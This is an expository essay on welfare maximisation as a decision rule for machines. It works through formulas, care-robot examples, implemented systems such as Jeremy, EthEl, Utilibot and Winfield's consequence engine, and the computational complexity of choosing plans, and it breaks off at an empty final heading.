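# Welfare maximisation as a decision rule for artificial agents: computation, impartiality and consistency

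## What rule would a welfare-maximising machine follow?

A welfare-maximising machine is an artificial agent that compares its options and takes the one that leads to the most total welfare, counting everyone's welfare equally. The proposal belongs to machine ethics, a field between computer science and moral philosophy in which researchers look for ways to build moral standards into machines. They call a machine an "artificial moral agent" if its choices follow some standard of right and wrong, whether or not it is conscious. A care robot, a self-driving car or a program that allocates hospital beds could qualify.

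Welfare means how well a being's life goes for that being. Some philosophers think it consists in pleasure, others in satisfied preferences, and others in a longer list of goods. A state of affairs is a complete way the world could be as a result of an action, so it includes the action's side effects and later effects as well as its intended ones. The option set contains the actions or plans that the agent compares on a given occasion.

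### The rule as a formula

Call the option set A, and number the beings whose lives the choice could affect from 1 to n. Write wᵢ(a) for the welfare of being i if the agent takes option a. The value of an option is the sum

W(a) = w₁(a) + w₂(a) + … + wₙ(a) = Σᵢ wᵢ(a)

and the rule is to choose an option a in A for which W(a) is at least as large as it is for every other option in A. W is a value function: it assigns each outcome a single number.

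This version works only if the agent knows what each option will lead to, and it usually doesn't. The expected form of the rule covers the usual case. If s stands for the different ways things might turn out, and P(s | a) for the probability of s once the agent takes option a, then expected welfare is

EW(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) × Σᵢ wᵢ(a, s)

The expected form of the rule multiplies the total welfare in each possible outcome by the probability of that outcome, then adds up the results. An act can be right under this form but wrong under the form that uses the actual outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* gives the example of Alice, who buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home, after which the bus crashes and the teenager dies. Alice did the wrong thing judged by what actually happened, but the right thing judged by what she had reason to expect. A machine has to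 choose before it knows the outcome, so a programmer can only hope to use the expected form.

*Consequentialism and Machine Ethics* (Josiah Della Foresta, 2020), an essay published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, divides the rule into three parts. The rule is teleological, so an option is right or wrong only because of its outcome. A past promise, for example, matters only through the effects of breaking it. The rule is also maximising, so an option is wrong if another would have a better outcome. Finally, it is impartial, so equal amounts of welfare count equally, whoever has them and whatever their relationship to the agent.

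An agent can adopt some of these parts without the others. An egoist judges by outcomes and maximises, but considers only one person's welfare. A "satisficing" agent judges outcomes impartially, but accepts any option that yields enough welfare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy splits classic utilitarianism, the historical parent of the rule, into eleven claims, most pairs of which are logically independent. Several of these claims are implicit in the formula. The Σ sign, for instance, commits the agent to adding welfare across people and to maximising the total rather than the average. The instruction "maximise welfare" leaves such choices open. Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton (2009), in *Which consequentialism*, called them the "free variables" of consequentialism and presented them as a difficulty for anyone who hopes to run a machine on it.

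The formula does not specify how to build such a machine. In *Towards the Ethical Robot*, first presented at a workshop in 1991, James Gips listed four things that a robot of this kind could use: a way to describe the situation in the world, a way to generate possible actions, a way to predict what each action would lead to, and a way to evaluate the result. He thought only the evaluation was the "ethical" component, though he did not want to play down how hard the prediction would be. In the notation above, W is the ethical component, and the option set and the probabilities have to come from somewhere else.

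### A care robot with three options

Suppose a care robot is on night duty when two patients, Ada and Ben, need help at the same moment. The robot can attend to Ada, attend to Ben, or call the nurse, who is resting. The numbers below are invented. They give the change in each person's welfare compared with the robot doing nothing. (Using changes in place of levels makes no difference to the choice, because it takes the same amount off every total.)

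| Option | Ada | Ben | Nurse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attend to Ada | +6 | −4 | 0 | 2 |
| Attend to Ben | −1 | +5 | 0 | 4 |
| Call the nurse | +3 | +3 | −1 | 5 |

The robot calls the nurse because that option has the highest total welfare, even though it is nobody's first choice. Ada would do best if the robot came to her, Ben would do best if it came to him, and the nurse would rather sleep.

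If Ada and Ben swap numbers in every row, attending to Ada still totals 2 (−4 + 6 + 0) and the other totals stay at 4 and 5, so the robot still calls the nurse. A rule has this property, called anonymity, if exchanging who gets which welfare level leaves its ranking unchanged. Anonymity doesn't require adding welfare levels, however. A rule that ranked options only by the welfare of the worst-off person would also be anonymous, and under that rule attending to Ben and calling the nurse would tie at −1 each.

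The rule can be made partial by multiplying each person's welfare by a weight before adding, as in the general form that Gips gives. Equal weights make the robot a utilitarian. A weight of 1 for oneself and 0 for everyone else makes an egoist, and the reverse makes an altruist. The weights could also be heavier for people who are badly off, or for people the agent knows. Suppose Ada's family paid for the robot and had it count her welfare three times. Attending to Ada then scores 18 − 4 + 0 = 14, attending to Ben −3 + 5 + 0 = 2, and calling the nurse 9 + 3 − 1 = 11. The robot goes to Ada, as it would with any weight on her above 2.

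Uncertainty can also change the choice. Suppose the weights are equal again, but there is only an 80% chance that the nurse hears the call. If she doesn't, the delay lowers Ada's welfare by 3 and Ben's by 2, a total of −5. Calling her then has an expected welfare of 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × (−5) = 3, which is below the 4 from attending to Ben. Calling her is the best option again only if she is more than 90% likely to hear.

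### Criteria, procedures and programs

A criterion of rightness is what makes an action right, whether or not anyone can use it to decide. A decision procedure is the series of steps an agent follows to reach a choice. The two can differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an investor whose criterion of a good investment is its total return, but whose best procedure may still be to buy an index fund and leave it alone. Similarly, a care robot with the fixed instruction "when two patients need help at once, call the nurse" would satisfy the welfare criterion in the table without adding anything up. There is a long-running dispute over whether a machine ought to calculate or follow instructions like that one.

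A problem is computable if some program always halts with the right answer to it. It is tractable if some program solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a polynomial such as n² or n³, where n is the size of the problem. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) illustrates the difference with a salad bar. If you just want every ingredient you like, you only have to look at each one once. But if the taste depends on the combination and you want the best salad, the obvious method is to consider every possible salad, and 30 ingredients make 1,073,741,823 of them. The problem is computable, but this method is impractical because it would take about 34 years at one salad per second.

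Once somebody has filled in the care robot's table, adding it up is easy by either standard. With m options and n beings, a program reads m × n numbers and compares m totals.

### From Hutcheson to machine ethics

The idea of calculating which action is morally best is about two centuries older than the computer. In his *Inquiry* of 1725, the Scots-Irish philosopher Francis Hutcheson wrote that the best action is the one that "procures the greatest Happiness for the greatest Numbers". He took the arithmetic seriously, holding that the virtue of an action increases with the quantity of good and with the number of people who enjoy it. He also wanted the agent to compute probabilities on both sides when an action might set a bad precedent. He admitted that applying mathematics to morals would look "extravagant and wild" at first.

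Hutcheson's rule was not yet the modern one. He let the "Dignity, or moral Importance of Persons" make up for numbers, which in effect gives some people more weight than others. His best-known equation, M = B × A, sets the good a person produces (M) equal to their benevolence (B) times their ability (A), so dividing M by A gives a score for the person's character. This fits the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *History of Utilitarianism*, according to which Hutcheson located value in motives and not in the states of affairs they bring about. Scholars still disagree about whether he was a utilitarian.

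Jeremy Bentham's *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* of 1789 comes much closer to a program. Bentham starts with one person whom the act affects. He adds up the value of each pleasure it produces for that person, immediate and later, does the same for the pains, and strikes a balance. He repeats this for everyone else concerned, then sums the balances. Each person's balance is wᵢ(a), and the final sum is the Σ. Bentham scored a pleasure by its intensity, duration, certainty and nearness in time, along with its tendency to lead to more pleasure and its tendency not to lead to pain. Certainty corresponds to probability in the expected form. Nearness has no counterpart in the formula above, where welfare next year counts as much as welfare today. Bentham did not expect anyone to follow the whole procedure before every moral judgment, but he thought people could keep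 it in view and follow it as closely as they could.

Gips found consequentialist theories at first glance the most "scientific" and the easiest to implement in robots. But nobody knew how to predict happiness in a form that could be added up, or even compared, across people, and he concluded that systems of moral rules seemed to offer more hope. The difficulty with those systems was deciding what to do when two rules conflict. Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen later programmed the utilitarian sum, in a 2005 system named Jeremy, after Bentham. Della Foresta's case for the welfare rule starts from the problem of conflicting rules that Gips had seen.

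### Della Foresta's argument

A machine working without supervision may meet a situation for which its moral code has no answer. It can stop and call for help, or carry on as though nothing were wrong, and on a motorway either response may injure people. Della Foresta therefore argues that a moral theory for machines must always return an action, and he thinks that theories with several independent duties cannot guarantee this. His main example is Thomas Powers's proposal to have a machine test its rules of action by Kant's standard, roughly whether everyone could act on the same rule. Della Foresta grants that this approach is consistent and that a computer could handle it, but it has no way to rank two rules that both pass the test and require incompatible actions.

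The welfare rule has no such gap. Ada's need and Ben's need favour different actions, but the care robot counts both in the same sum and compares the totals. The case is stronger than Della Foresta makes it, because every finite list of numbers has a largest member, so a machine with a finite set of options and a number for each always has an option to choose. If two options tie for first place, it can pick one at random. Computers also compare totals more reliably than people do, and a program is impartial unless someone writes a bias into it. Della Foresta cites Anderson and colleagues' work as a demonstration that a machine can compute right action in this way.

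He also considers mixing theories, so that the machine maximises welfare during a crisis and follows Kantian rules the rest of the time. He suspects that this would make the machine unpredictable, though he doesn't claim to refute the idea.

An obvious objection is that no person or machine knows enough to supply the numbers the formula needs. Della Foresta answers that the machine only needs to be as ethical as a human being, and human beings use shortcuts. A machine could give priority to its immediate surroundings and heavily discount effects far in the future. That is reasonable engineering, but a robot that attends only to the people near it no longer treats equal welfare equally. The formula also can't justify the robot's choices unless somebody shows that the shortcut leads to good welfare totals.

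Della Foresta defends consequentialism as a family of theories, but his argument supports only those that measure value on a single scale, because a single scale prevents conflicts. Some consequentialist theories recognise several values, such as welfare, knowledge and fairness, and some of their advocates hold that certain values cannot be compared at all. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, this leaves room for dilemmas that have no resolution. The welfare rule has a single scale by construction, provided that everyone's welfare can be placed on it.

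Della Foresta's worked example involves two self-driving cars on a crowded motorway. Vehicle A, in the right lane, carries five people, and vehicle B, in the left lane, carries one. The cars can communicate, and there is other traffic in front of and behind them. A third car, with a human driver, veers onto the road and is about to hit A. If A does nothing (S0), the collision happens and endangers an unknown number of people behind. If A brakes or accelerates hard (S1), it avoids the collision but may cause a chain of others. The third option (S2) requires both cars to act together. B drives off the road, sacrificing its passenger, and A swerves into the empty lane.

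| Decision | People affected | People harmed |
|---|---|---|
| S0: A does nothing | more than 5 | more than 5 |
| S1: A brakes or accelerates | more than 5 | more than 5 |
| S2: B leaves the road, A takes its lane | at least 6 | at least 1 |

Lower values are better in both columns. Della Foresta concludes that S2 is obligatory. If B's manufacturer had instead programmed it to always protect its own passenger, perhaps because such cars sell better, B would stay in its lane and A could choose only between S0 and S1.

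S2 may well be the right choice in Della Foresta's story, but his table doesn't establish that. The first column cannot separate the options, because "more than 5" and "at least 6" mean the same thing when counting whole people. The second column contains only lower bounds. S0 might harm six people and S2 one, or B's exit might make the cars behind it swerve, so that S2 harms eight and S0 still harms six. Both possibilities fit the table, but they give opposite rankings. The columns also count people regardless of how badly they are harmed, so a bruise weighs as much as a death, and Della Foresta gives no rule for trading one column against the other if they disagreed. He calls the example an oversimplification and says that a real system would use probabilities. An expected welfare for each option would determine the ranking, but the cars would have to calculate those values in the seconds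 before the crash.

His case for the rule comes down to three claims:

1. The rule is computable. A program can find an option with the highest welfare, or the highest expected welfare, and can do so in time to act on it.
2. The rule always gives a verdict. Whatever the option set, there is something in it that the machine ought to do.
3. The verdicts are consistent. Duties never collide, and the choices that the rule yields on different occasions, or for different machines, fit together.

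## What have machines built on this rule done?

Researchers have built only a handful of machines that choose by comparing welfare, all as demonstrations. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) knew of just two earlier projects that had put moral principles into physical robots, and neither robot chose by adding up everyone's welfare. The programs that did add it up ran on ordinary computers and used numbers supplied by people.

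### Jeremy

Jeremy, the 2005 program named after Bentham, is the simplest of these machines. The user enters an action and the name of a person it affects, then picks a rough description of how pleasant the action would be for that person and how likely that effect is. The user repeats this for everyone affected and every action under consideration. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) gives the numbers behind the descriptions. "Very pleasurable" counts as 2, "somewhat pleasurable" as 1, neutral as 0, and the two grades of displeasure as −1 and −2. "Very likely" counts as 0.8, "somewhat likely" as 0.5 and "not very likely" as 0.2. Jeremy multiplies the two numbers for each person, adds up the products for each action, and shows the action with the highest total, or all the tied actions if more than one has that total.

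Suppose Clara has one free evening, and can either visit a lonely uncle or go to a friend's party. She enters the following (invented) estimates:

| Person | Visit the uncle | Go to the party |
|---|---|---|
| Uncle | 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 | −1 × 0.5 = −0.5 |
| Clara | −1 × 0.5 = −0.5 | 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 |
| Friend | −1 × 0.2 = −0.2 | 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 |
| Total | 0.9 | 1.3 |

Jeremy recommends the party. But if Clara changes her menu choice for how displeasurable her uncle would find a lonely evening from "somewhat" to "very", the party's score falls to 0.8 and Jeremy recommends the visit. The menus are also too coarse for some choices. Jeremy gives a certain outcome no more weight than a very likely one, and because Clara gives one estimate per person, she can't enter an action that might turn out well or badly for the same person, such as the care robot's call to a nurse who may not hear it.

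Anderson and colleagues wrote that the theory behind Jeremy is consistent, complete and can be made practical. By their narrow definitions, a theory is consistent if it never makes the same action both right and wrong in the same circumstances, complete if it determines how to act in any dilemma, and practical if we can follow it. Any rule that compares totals is consistent in this sense, because an action either has the highest total or it doesn't. This requirement is much weaker than Della Foresta's third claim, which also requires choices on different occasions and by different machines to fit together. Jeremy shows that a machine can do the arithmetic and always return an answer, but only about the options that somebody typed in.

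The team also thought that an ideal version of Jeremy might follow the theory better than people do, provided it had the same data as a person, because a program can do the arithmetic strictly, be impartial and consider every possible action. Jeremy itself reliably does only the arithmetic. It gives each entry equal weight, but it cannot tell whether Clara has exaggerated how much she would enjoy the party.

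### Why the Andersons gave up the single sum

Anderson and colleagues' fourth test for a moral theory was agreement with the intuitions of expert ethicists, and they thought most ethicists would say the welfare rule fails it. The rule can permit killing one person to save five and, more generally, can override a person's rights whenever doing so raises total welfare. So they turned to the British philosopher W. D. Ross, who had listed seven duties: keeping promises, making amends, returning favours, justice, doing good, avoiding harm and improving oneself. A stronger duty can override any of these in a particular case. Ross relied on intuition to decide which duty is stronger, so his theory had the same problem with conflicting rules that had troubled Gips. To solve it, the team had a program learn from examples how to resolve the conflicts.

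Their first attempt, MedEthEx, dealt with a single kind of dilemma, in which a competent adult patient refuses a treatment and a health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Each option receives a score for avoiding harm, for doing good and for respecting the patient's autonomy, on scales that run between −2 and 2. These scales allow 18 possible cases. The team gave the program the right answers to four of them, with the reversed answers as examples of wrong ones. From these, the program derived the principle that a health worker should challenge the refusal if the patient's decision isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow some harm or forgo a large benefit. This principle gave the correct answer in the other 14 cases, where "correct" meant agreement with two published bioethicists and the project's own ethicist. The test therefore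 shows that the program captured their judgments, but not whether other ethicists would share them.

The learned principle can give a different answer from adding up the scores. In one training case, a patient refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly cure a life-threatening infection, because of a long-standing religious belief. Accepting the refusal scores −2 for allowing severe harm and +2 for respecting a fully autonomous decision. Trying again to change the patient's mind scores −1 for autonomy and, if it would probably prevent the harm, +2 for doing so. The totals favour trying again by 1 to 0, but the ethicists' answer is to accept the refusal. The team had already concluded that adding up duties with fixed weights could not capture how the duties relate to one another.

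EthEl, an eldercare system, applied the same principle to reminding patients to take their medicine. An overseer, usually a doctor, enters when the medicine is due, the most harm that missing it could cause, how many hours that harm would take to develop, the most good the medicine could do, and how many hours it would take to lose that benefit. EthEl uses these to update its scores as time passes. *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?*, a philosophical critique of the system, gives an example with the scores in the order harm, benefit, autonomy. When a dose is an hour late and nothing bad can happen yet, reminding scores (0, 0, −1) and not reminding scores (0, 0, 2), so EthEl doesn't remind the patient. Later the scores for reminding rise to (1, 1, −1) and then to (2, 2, −1), and EthEl gives the reminder. If the patient keeps refusing, it eventually notifies the overseer.

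The critique explains the first choice by adding up each set of scores, which gives −1 against 2, but EthEl subtracts the scores one duty at a time and checks the differences against its learned principle. The critique's own proposal is closer to the welfare rule. It accepts Ross's duties as a starting point for machines, but argues that a properly programmed machine may eventually have only one duty, to bring about enough expected welfare, not necessarily the maximum.

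*Robot Be Good* (Anderson and Anderson, 2010) describes Nao, a small humanoid robot controlled by the principle. Nao could find a patient, walk over with the medicine, talk to the patient and email the overseer. The Andersons believed it was the first robot to act on an ethical principle, but acknowledged that it could choose among only a few options.

The slides for Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2017), in *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, show a later version with more options, with six actions scored on seven duties when the robot has a reminder to give. Three of the duties score zero for every action, so the table below gives only the other four. The last column is a plain sum of the scores, which the robot did not use.

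| Action | Honour commitments | Stay ready | Do good to patient | Respect autonomy | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge battery | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Remind | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Engage patient | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −3 |
| Warn | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| Notify overseer | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −4 |
| Seek a task | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Adding produces a three-way tie between charging, reminding and looking for something to do, but the learned principle picks reminding. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) went on to run the approach in simulation and on a real robot. By this stage the work differed greatly from Jeremy. "Stay ready" is a duty to keep the machine working, which would count in a sum of welfare only through its effects on people.

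### Utilibot, a design for a utilitarian household robot

Christopher Cloos kept the single scale in his design for a household robot, which he presented at the same 2005 symposium as Jeremy. The robot would mop the floor, make tea, clean the kitchen counter and respond to medical emergencies. *The Utilibot Project* (Cloos, 2005) sketches the system and reports no trials of a finished robot.

The robot would get its information from a medical questionnaire, sensors around the home and a wearable monitor that transmits heart activity, blood pressure, temperature, breathing and blood oxygen. Two probability models would estimate the person's health and the hazards in the house, such as the chance that someone will fall on a wet kitchen floor. A third would add the robot's possible actions and the value of their results. A planner would then work out the action with the highest expected value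 in every situation the robot might enter, because the best first action often depends on what happens next. For example, the robot should mop only if nobody is likely to walk through while the floor dries.

Cloos measured welfare by vital signs, from −1000 for death to +1000 for optimal readings. He thought this avoided arbitrariness because doctors know what a healthy blood pressure is. But that knowledge fixes only the ends of the scale, not the points between them. Cloos suggested that a body temperature of 108°F, which he took to be fatal, should score −1000 and a high fever of 104°F perhaps −800. Taken at face value, these numbers make being sure to have a 104°F fever exactly as bad as a 90% chance of death with a 10% chance of perfect health, since 0.9 × (−1000) + 0.1 × 1000 = −800. Hardly anyone would accept that trade. The robot would have no way to notice this error, though a person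 who did could easily correct it.

The robot's decisions also depend on accurate medical facts. Cloos lists giving aspirin among the robot's harmless emergency responses and recommends it for strokes. Doctors now advise against giving aspirin for a suspected stroke until a scan has ruled out bleeding in the brain, because aspirin can make a bleed worse. A robot that maximised expected welfare using Cloos's probabilities could have calculated perfectly and still harmed the patient.

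Utilibot 1.0 would also have looked after only one person, so it would not have had to be impartial between people. Cloos planned to add measurement of pleasure and pain in version 2.0 and a second person in version 3.0, which he expected to need additional tools from game theory.

### The robot that could not choose whom to save

In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) describe a robot they built to predict the consequences of its own actions. They used e-pucks, small wheeled robots, in an arena of 220 by 180 centimetres with a "virtual hole" 60 centimetres across. The ethical robot, A, could detect the hole through a tracking system, but a second robot, H, which stood in for a human, could not. Every half-second, A's predictive software, called a "consequence engine", simulated about 30 possible moves for A, together with what H would do, over the next ten seconds.

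They explain the choice with a simplified example in which a person and a robot are both near a hole. Each move has one danger score for the person and one for the robot, from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal). A low-speed collision scores 4. This report adds the totals for comparison.

| Robot's move | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | 20 |
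| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Winfield's robot moves ahead right and bumps into the person before she reaches the hole. Minimising total danger would lead to the same move, but the robot follows a different rule. If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, it protects itself; otherwise it picks the move least dangerous for her. If a collision scored 6 for each of them, intercepting would total 12, and a robot that minimised the total would let her fall, while Winfield's would still intercept. Winfield's robot compares consequences, as the welfare rule does, but always puts the person's safety before its own.

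In the first experiment A was alone, and it reached its goal every time without entering the hole. In the second, H headed straight for the hole. Every time, A left its route and got in H's way, and H's collision avoidance turned H aside.

The third experiment added another stand-in for a person, H2. Both stand-ins started at the same distance from the hole and moved towards it. A rescued at least one of them in 19 of 33 runs (about 58%), including 3 runs (9%) in which it rescued both. It rescued neither in the other 14.

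In one of the failed runs, A detected the danger to both robots after 5.7 seconds. The situation was nearly symmetrical, so moving towards H scored about as well as moving towards H2. The engine also started afresh every half-second with no memory of its previous choice, so setting off towards one robot didn't commit A to finishing the rescue. A tried to save both at once, and by 10.5 seconds it had missed its chance to save either. It then turned back towards its original goal. Winfield (2014), in *On internal models, part 2*, calls this behaviour "dithering".

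The successful runs depended largely on luck. The robots never started in exactly the same positions or at exactly the same time, so the engine sometimes detected danger to one of them first. A then went to rescue that one, and once it was safe, the problem was the same as in the second experiment. If enough time remained, A saved the other robot too.

This failure bears on the claim that a maximising machine always has a verdict. The rule gave A a move every half-second, yet A saved neither robot in 14 runs. A rule that chooses one move at a time can always give an answer and still produce a bad plan. If A had chosen between whole plans, such as "intercept H, then H2 if there is time", and kept to its choice, a coin toss would probably have saved at least one robot in most runs. The welfare rule permits a coin toss when H and H2 count equally. Winfield and colleagues considered adding a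 tie-breaking rule but left it out because they thought it should be chosen for ethical reasons rather than engineering ones.

In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?*, Winfield writes that a practical reason to build a robot around consequences is that a machine can estimate them. He does not claim that the robot is ethical in a sense a philosopher would accept.

### Uncertainty about what people value

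Jeremy and Utilibot both need somebody to say in advance what is good for people. In 2016 David Abel, James MacGlashan and Michael Littman proposed that a machine could try to find this out. They combined reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns which actions bring the most reward over time, with "partial observability", in which the agent cannot see everything relevant and has to keep a probability for each possibility. Cloos had wanted the same tool for Utilibot 2.0, to cope with unreliable sensors. Abel and colleagues also used it to handle uncertainty about human preferences.

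A machine built on this rule can have reason to ask before it acts. Suppose a care robot estimates a 50% chance that Ada wants company. A visit is worth +4 if she does and −4 if she doesn't, and leaving her alone is worth 0. Visiting without asking has an expected value of 0, the same as staying away. Suppose also that asking disturbs her, which counts as −1. Asking first and visiting only if she says yes then has an expected value of 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 − 1 = 1, so the robot should ask.

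Abel and colleagues tried the idea on two toy dilemmas. In one, the agent doesn't know whether it ought to bake people a cake or kill them, and it can ask. The framework makes the welfare numbers less fixed at the outset, but the researchers still had to specify which values were possible and how good each action would be under each of them.

### A library system from 2023

Programmers kept building such systems by hand into the 2020s. In *Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems* (2022), Woodgate and Ajmeri list seven works that applied utilitarianism in a framework for machines, including a planning model by Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel. They conclude that a designer has to define welfare before using such a principle.

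*Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2023) shows how much can depend on that definition. In its example, a student is searching a university library's system the night before a test. The system has other students' records, which show that they all borrowed the same book. It can recommend the book, which uses their data without consent, or ignore the data. If it recommends the book, there is a 60% chance that the student will use it and a 5% chance that the others will find out. The student has a 70% chance of passing with the book and a 30% chance without it.

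Recommending the book therefore gives a 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54 chance of a pass, against 0.30 for ignoring it. If a pass is worth 1 and discovery is worth −1, recommending has an expected value of 0.54 − 0.05 = 0.49, and the system recommends the book. If discovery is worth −5, the expected value is 0.54 − 0.25 = 0.29, just below 0.30, and the system ignores it. The two options are equal when discovery is worth −4.8. Kolker and colleagues chose the numbers by hand and say they are hard to set without knowing more, such as the student's grades and how the other students feel about their data.

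The system reaches these answers by a longer procedure, taken from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. It looks back from each possible outcome and checks whether the choice can be defended. Suppose discovery lowers welfare by 1, the system recommends the book, and the others do find out. Someone could object that ignoring the book would have turned out better, but the objection fails because recommending it had the higher expected value at the time. In the two runs above, this procedure gives the same choice as comparing expected welfare.

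The system can also combine welfare with rules. When Kolker and colleagues counted only the student's pass as valuable but prohibited the misuse of data, the two standards favoured different actions. Every outcome of recommending the book broke the rule, while ignoring the book was open to objection only if the student then failed, which had a 70% chance. The system therefore scored recommending at 0 and ignoring at 0.3, and ignored the book. It avoids the unpredictability that Della Foresta feared from mixed theories only because its designers added a further rule for settling conflicts between standards.

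The example also shows how impartiality can disappear when a programmer simplifies a problem. "The others find out" is a single event with a single negative value, so it counts the same whether there are three other students or three hundred. An impartial sum would need a separate value for each of them.

### Short lists and borrowed values

General-purpose language models have largely replaced these systems as the machines people ask for moral advice. The models answer dilemmas described in ordinary words, without anyone entering welfare numbers, so researchers have to test whether they compare options impartially. The older systems are easier to inspect because their options and values are explicit.

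| System | Options it compared | Source of the values |
|---|---|---|
| Jeremy | Whatever the user typed in | The user |
| EthEl | Remind or not; notify or not | A doctor's estimates and ethicists' judgments |
| Utilibot (design) | A few household and emergency tasks | Cloos, using medical ranges |
| Winfield's robot | About 30 moves | The engineers |
| Abel and colleagues' agent | A few actions in each toy dilemma | The researchers |
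| Library system | Two | The researchers |

In most of these systems, people did much of the describing, predicting and evaluating in advance, and the program compared the answers, which was never the hard part. Winfield's robot did the most itself, since it predicted the result of each move, and computing time limited how many moves it could consider. Its simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so half a second of computing could simulate 300 seconds of events, enough to follow 30 moves for ten seconds each. Looking 20 seconds ahead would have reduced the number of moves to 15.

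## How fast does the computation grow?

Choosing whole plans instead of single moves might have stopped Winfield's robot from dithering, but there are far more plans than moves. A robot that picks one of 30 moves every half-second for ten seconds has 30²⁰ possible plans, or about 3.5 × 10²⁹. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how the work of solving a problem grows with the problem's size, helps show when the work must grow this fast and when a better method can avoid it.

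### From one action to a plan

Stenseke separates the computation needed for prediction from the computation needed for choice by giving the agent an oracle, an imagined device that returns the value of any option in one step. The agent then only has to find the best option, and he makes this task harder in four stages, C1 to C4.

In C1 the agent picks one action from a list of n. A program queries the oracle about each action in turn and stores the best so far, so twice as many actions take twice as long. In C2 each outcome has several values, such as pleasure and fairness, which the program adds up. With i values per action, that takes n × i queries.

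C3 allows plans of one or two different actions. The value of a pair need not be the sum of the values of its actions (two medicines that each help may be dangerous together), so the program has to evaluate every pair separately. With n actions, there are n(n + 1)/2 possible plans, which is 10 for four actions. If order matters, there are n², or 16. Both numbers are polynomial in n, so C3 is tractable.

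C4 removes the limit of two. Each action is either in the plan or out of it, so n actions give 2ⁿ combinations, or 2ⁿ − 1 without the empty plan. Four actions give 15. If order matters, four actions give 64 plans: 4 of one action, 12 of two, 24 of three and 24 of four. The number of ordered plans grows like the factorial n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1, which soon far exceeds 2ⁿ. The times below assume that the oracle answers a billion questions a second.

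| Actions | Sets of actions | Time | Ordered plans | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | under a microsecond | 64 | under a microsecond |
| 10 | 1,023 | 1 microsecond | 9,864,100 | 0.01 seconds |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 0.001 seconds | 6.6 × 10¹⁸ | 210 years |
| 30 | 1.1 × 10⁹ | 1.1 seconds | 7.2 × 10³² | 2.3 × 10¹⁶ years |
| 60 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 37 years | 2.3 × 10⁸² | 7 × 10⁶⁵ years |

Stenseke says that going through every combination of 60 salad ingredients at a billion salads a second would take 37 billion years, but it would take about 37 years. He seems not to have divided by the billion, since 37 billion years is the time at one salad a second. His figure of 13 days for 50 ingredients is right, and ten more ingredients multiply it by 1,024, which also gives about 37 years. The error doesn't affect his argument, because a computer a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more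 actions in the same time, or about two more if order matters.

A better program would not help either if the oracle is its only source of information. If it queries every plan but one, the answers don't show whether the last plan is better than all the others. It therefore has to query all 2ⁿ − 1 plans to be certain of the best one. This argument doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture.

### A search that can return nothing

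The program that Stenseke prints for C1 has a bug. It starts with a best value of 0 and an action number of 0, and replaces them only when it finds an action with a higher value. If every action has a negative value, the program returns 0, which isn't the number of any action. For example, it fails to choose an outcome worth −1 over one worth −5.

Starting with the first action's value and number, and then comparing the rest, fixes the flaw. The repaired program makes the same n oracle queries. Stenseke's 2024 journal version again starts the search from default values and gives the same count of 3 + 5n operations, so it appears to keep the flaw.

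The preprint doesn't measure the values of outcomes against a baseline of doing nothing. If it did, as the care robot's table does, and if doing nothing were always an option, the 0 could be read as "do nothing". When every option is bad, the welfare rule selects the least bad one. Dilemmas in machine ethics often offer only bad options, so a programmer who copied the routine would get no answer in many of the cases the machine was built for.

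### Finding a good plan and checking one

Real machines have no oracle, so they calculate the value of a plan from a description of the situation, which may have a structure that saves work. For example, if the actions don't affect one another, the best plan consists of every action with a positive value, and a program can find it by checking n numbers, one for each action.

Many problems lie between these extremes. Suppose the care robot has 60 possible tasks and an eight-hour shift, which is too short for all of them. Each task takes a certain number of minutes and adds a certain amount of welfare. Is there a set of tasks that takes at most 480 minutes and adds at least 100 units of welfare? The robot can check a proposed set by adding up the minutes and the welfare, but finding such a set looks much harder.

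The class P contains the yes/no questions that some program can answer in polynomial time. The class NP contains the questions for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, as with the robot's shift. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would give a polynomial-time method for everything in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. The robot's shift is a version of the "knapsack" problem, which is NP-complete. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, but nobody has published a proof. If they are different, no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time solution.

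This robot can still plan its shift. A program can work out the most welfare obtainable in each number of minutes from 0 to 480 using only the first task, then using the first two, and so on. The resulting table has 60 × 481 = 28,860 entries, whereas there are more than 10¹⁸ sets of tasks. The method becomes slow only if the durations have many digits, as they would in nanoseconds, because the table then needs a column for every nanosecond. Complexity theorists measure the size of a problem by how much space it takes to write down, and a few extra digits add little to that size but make the table much larger. Knapsack can therefore be NP-hard even though a robot that counts in minutes can solve it easily.

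The table also works only if each task adds a fixed amount of welfare. It stops working if the values of enough tasks depend on each other, as when cleaning the kitchen is worth less if the robot cooks afterwards.

### Is this plan the best one?

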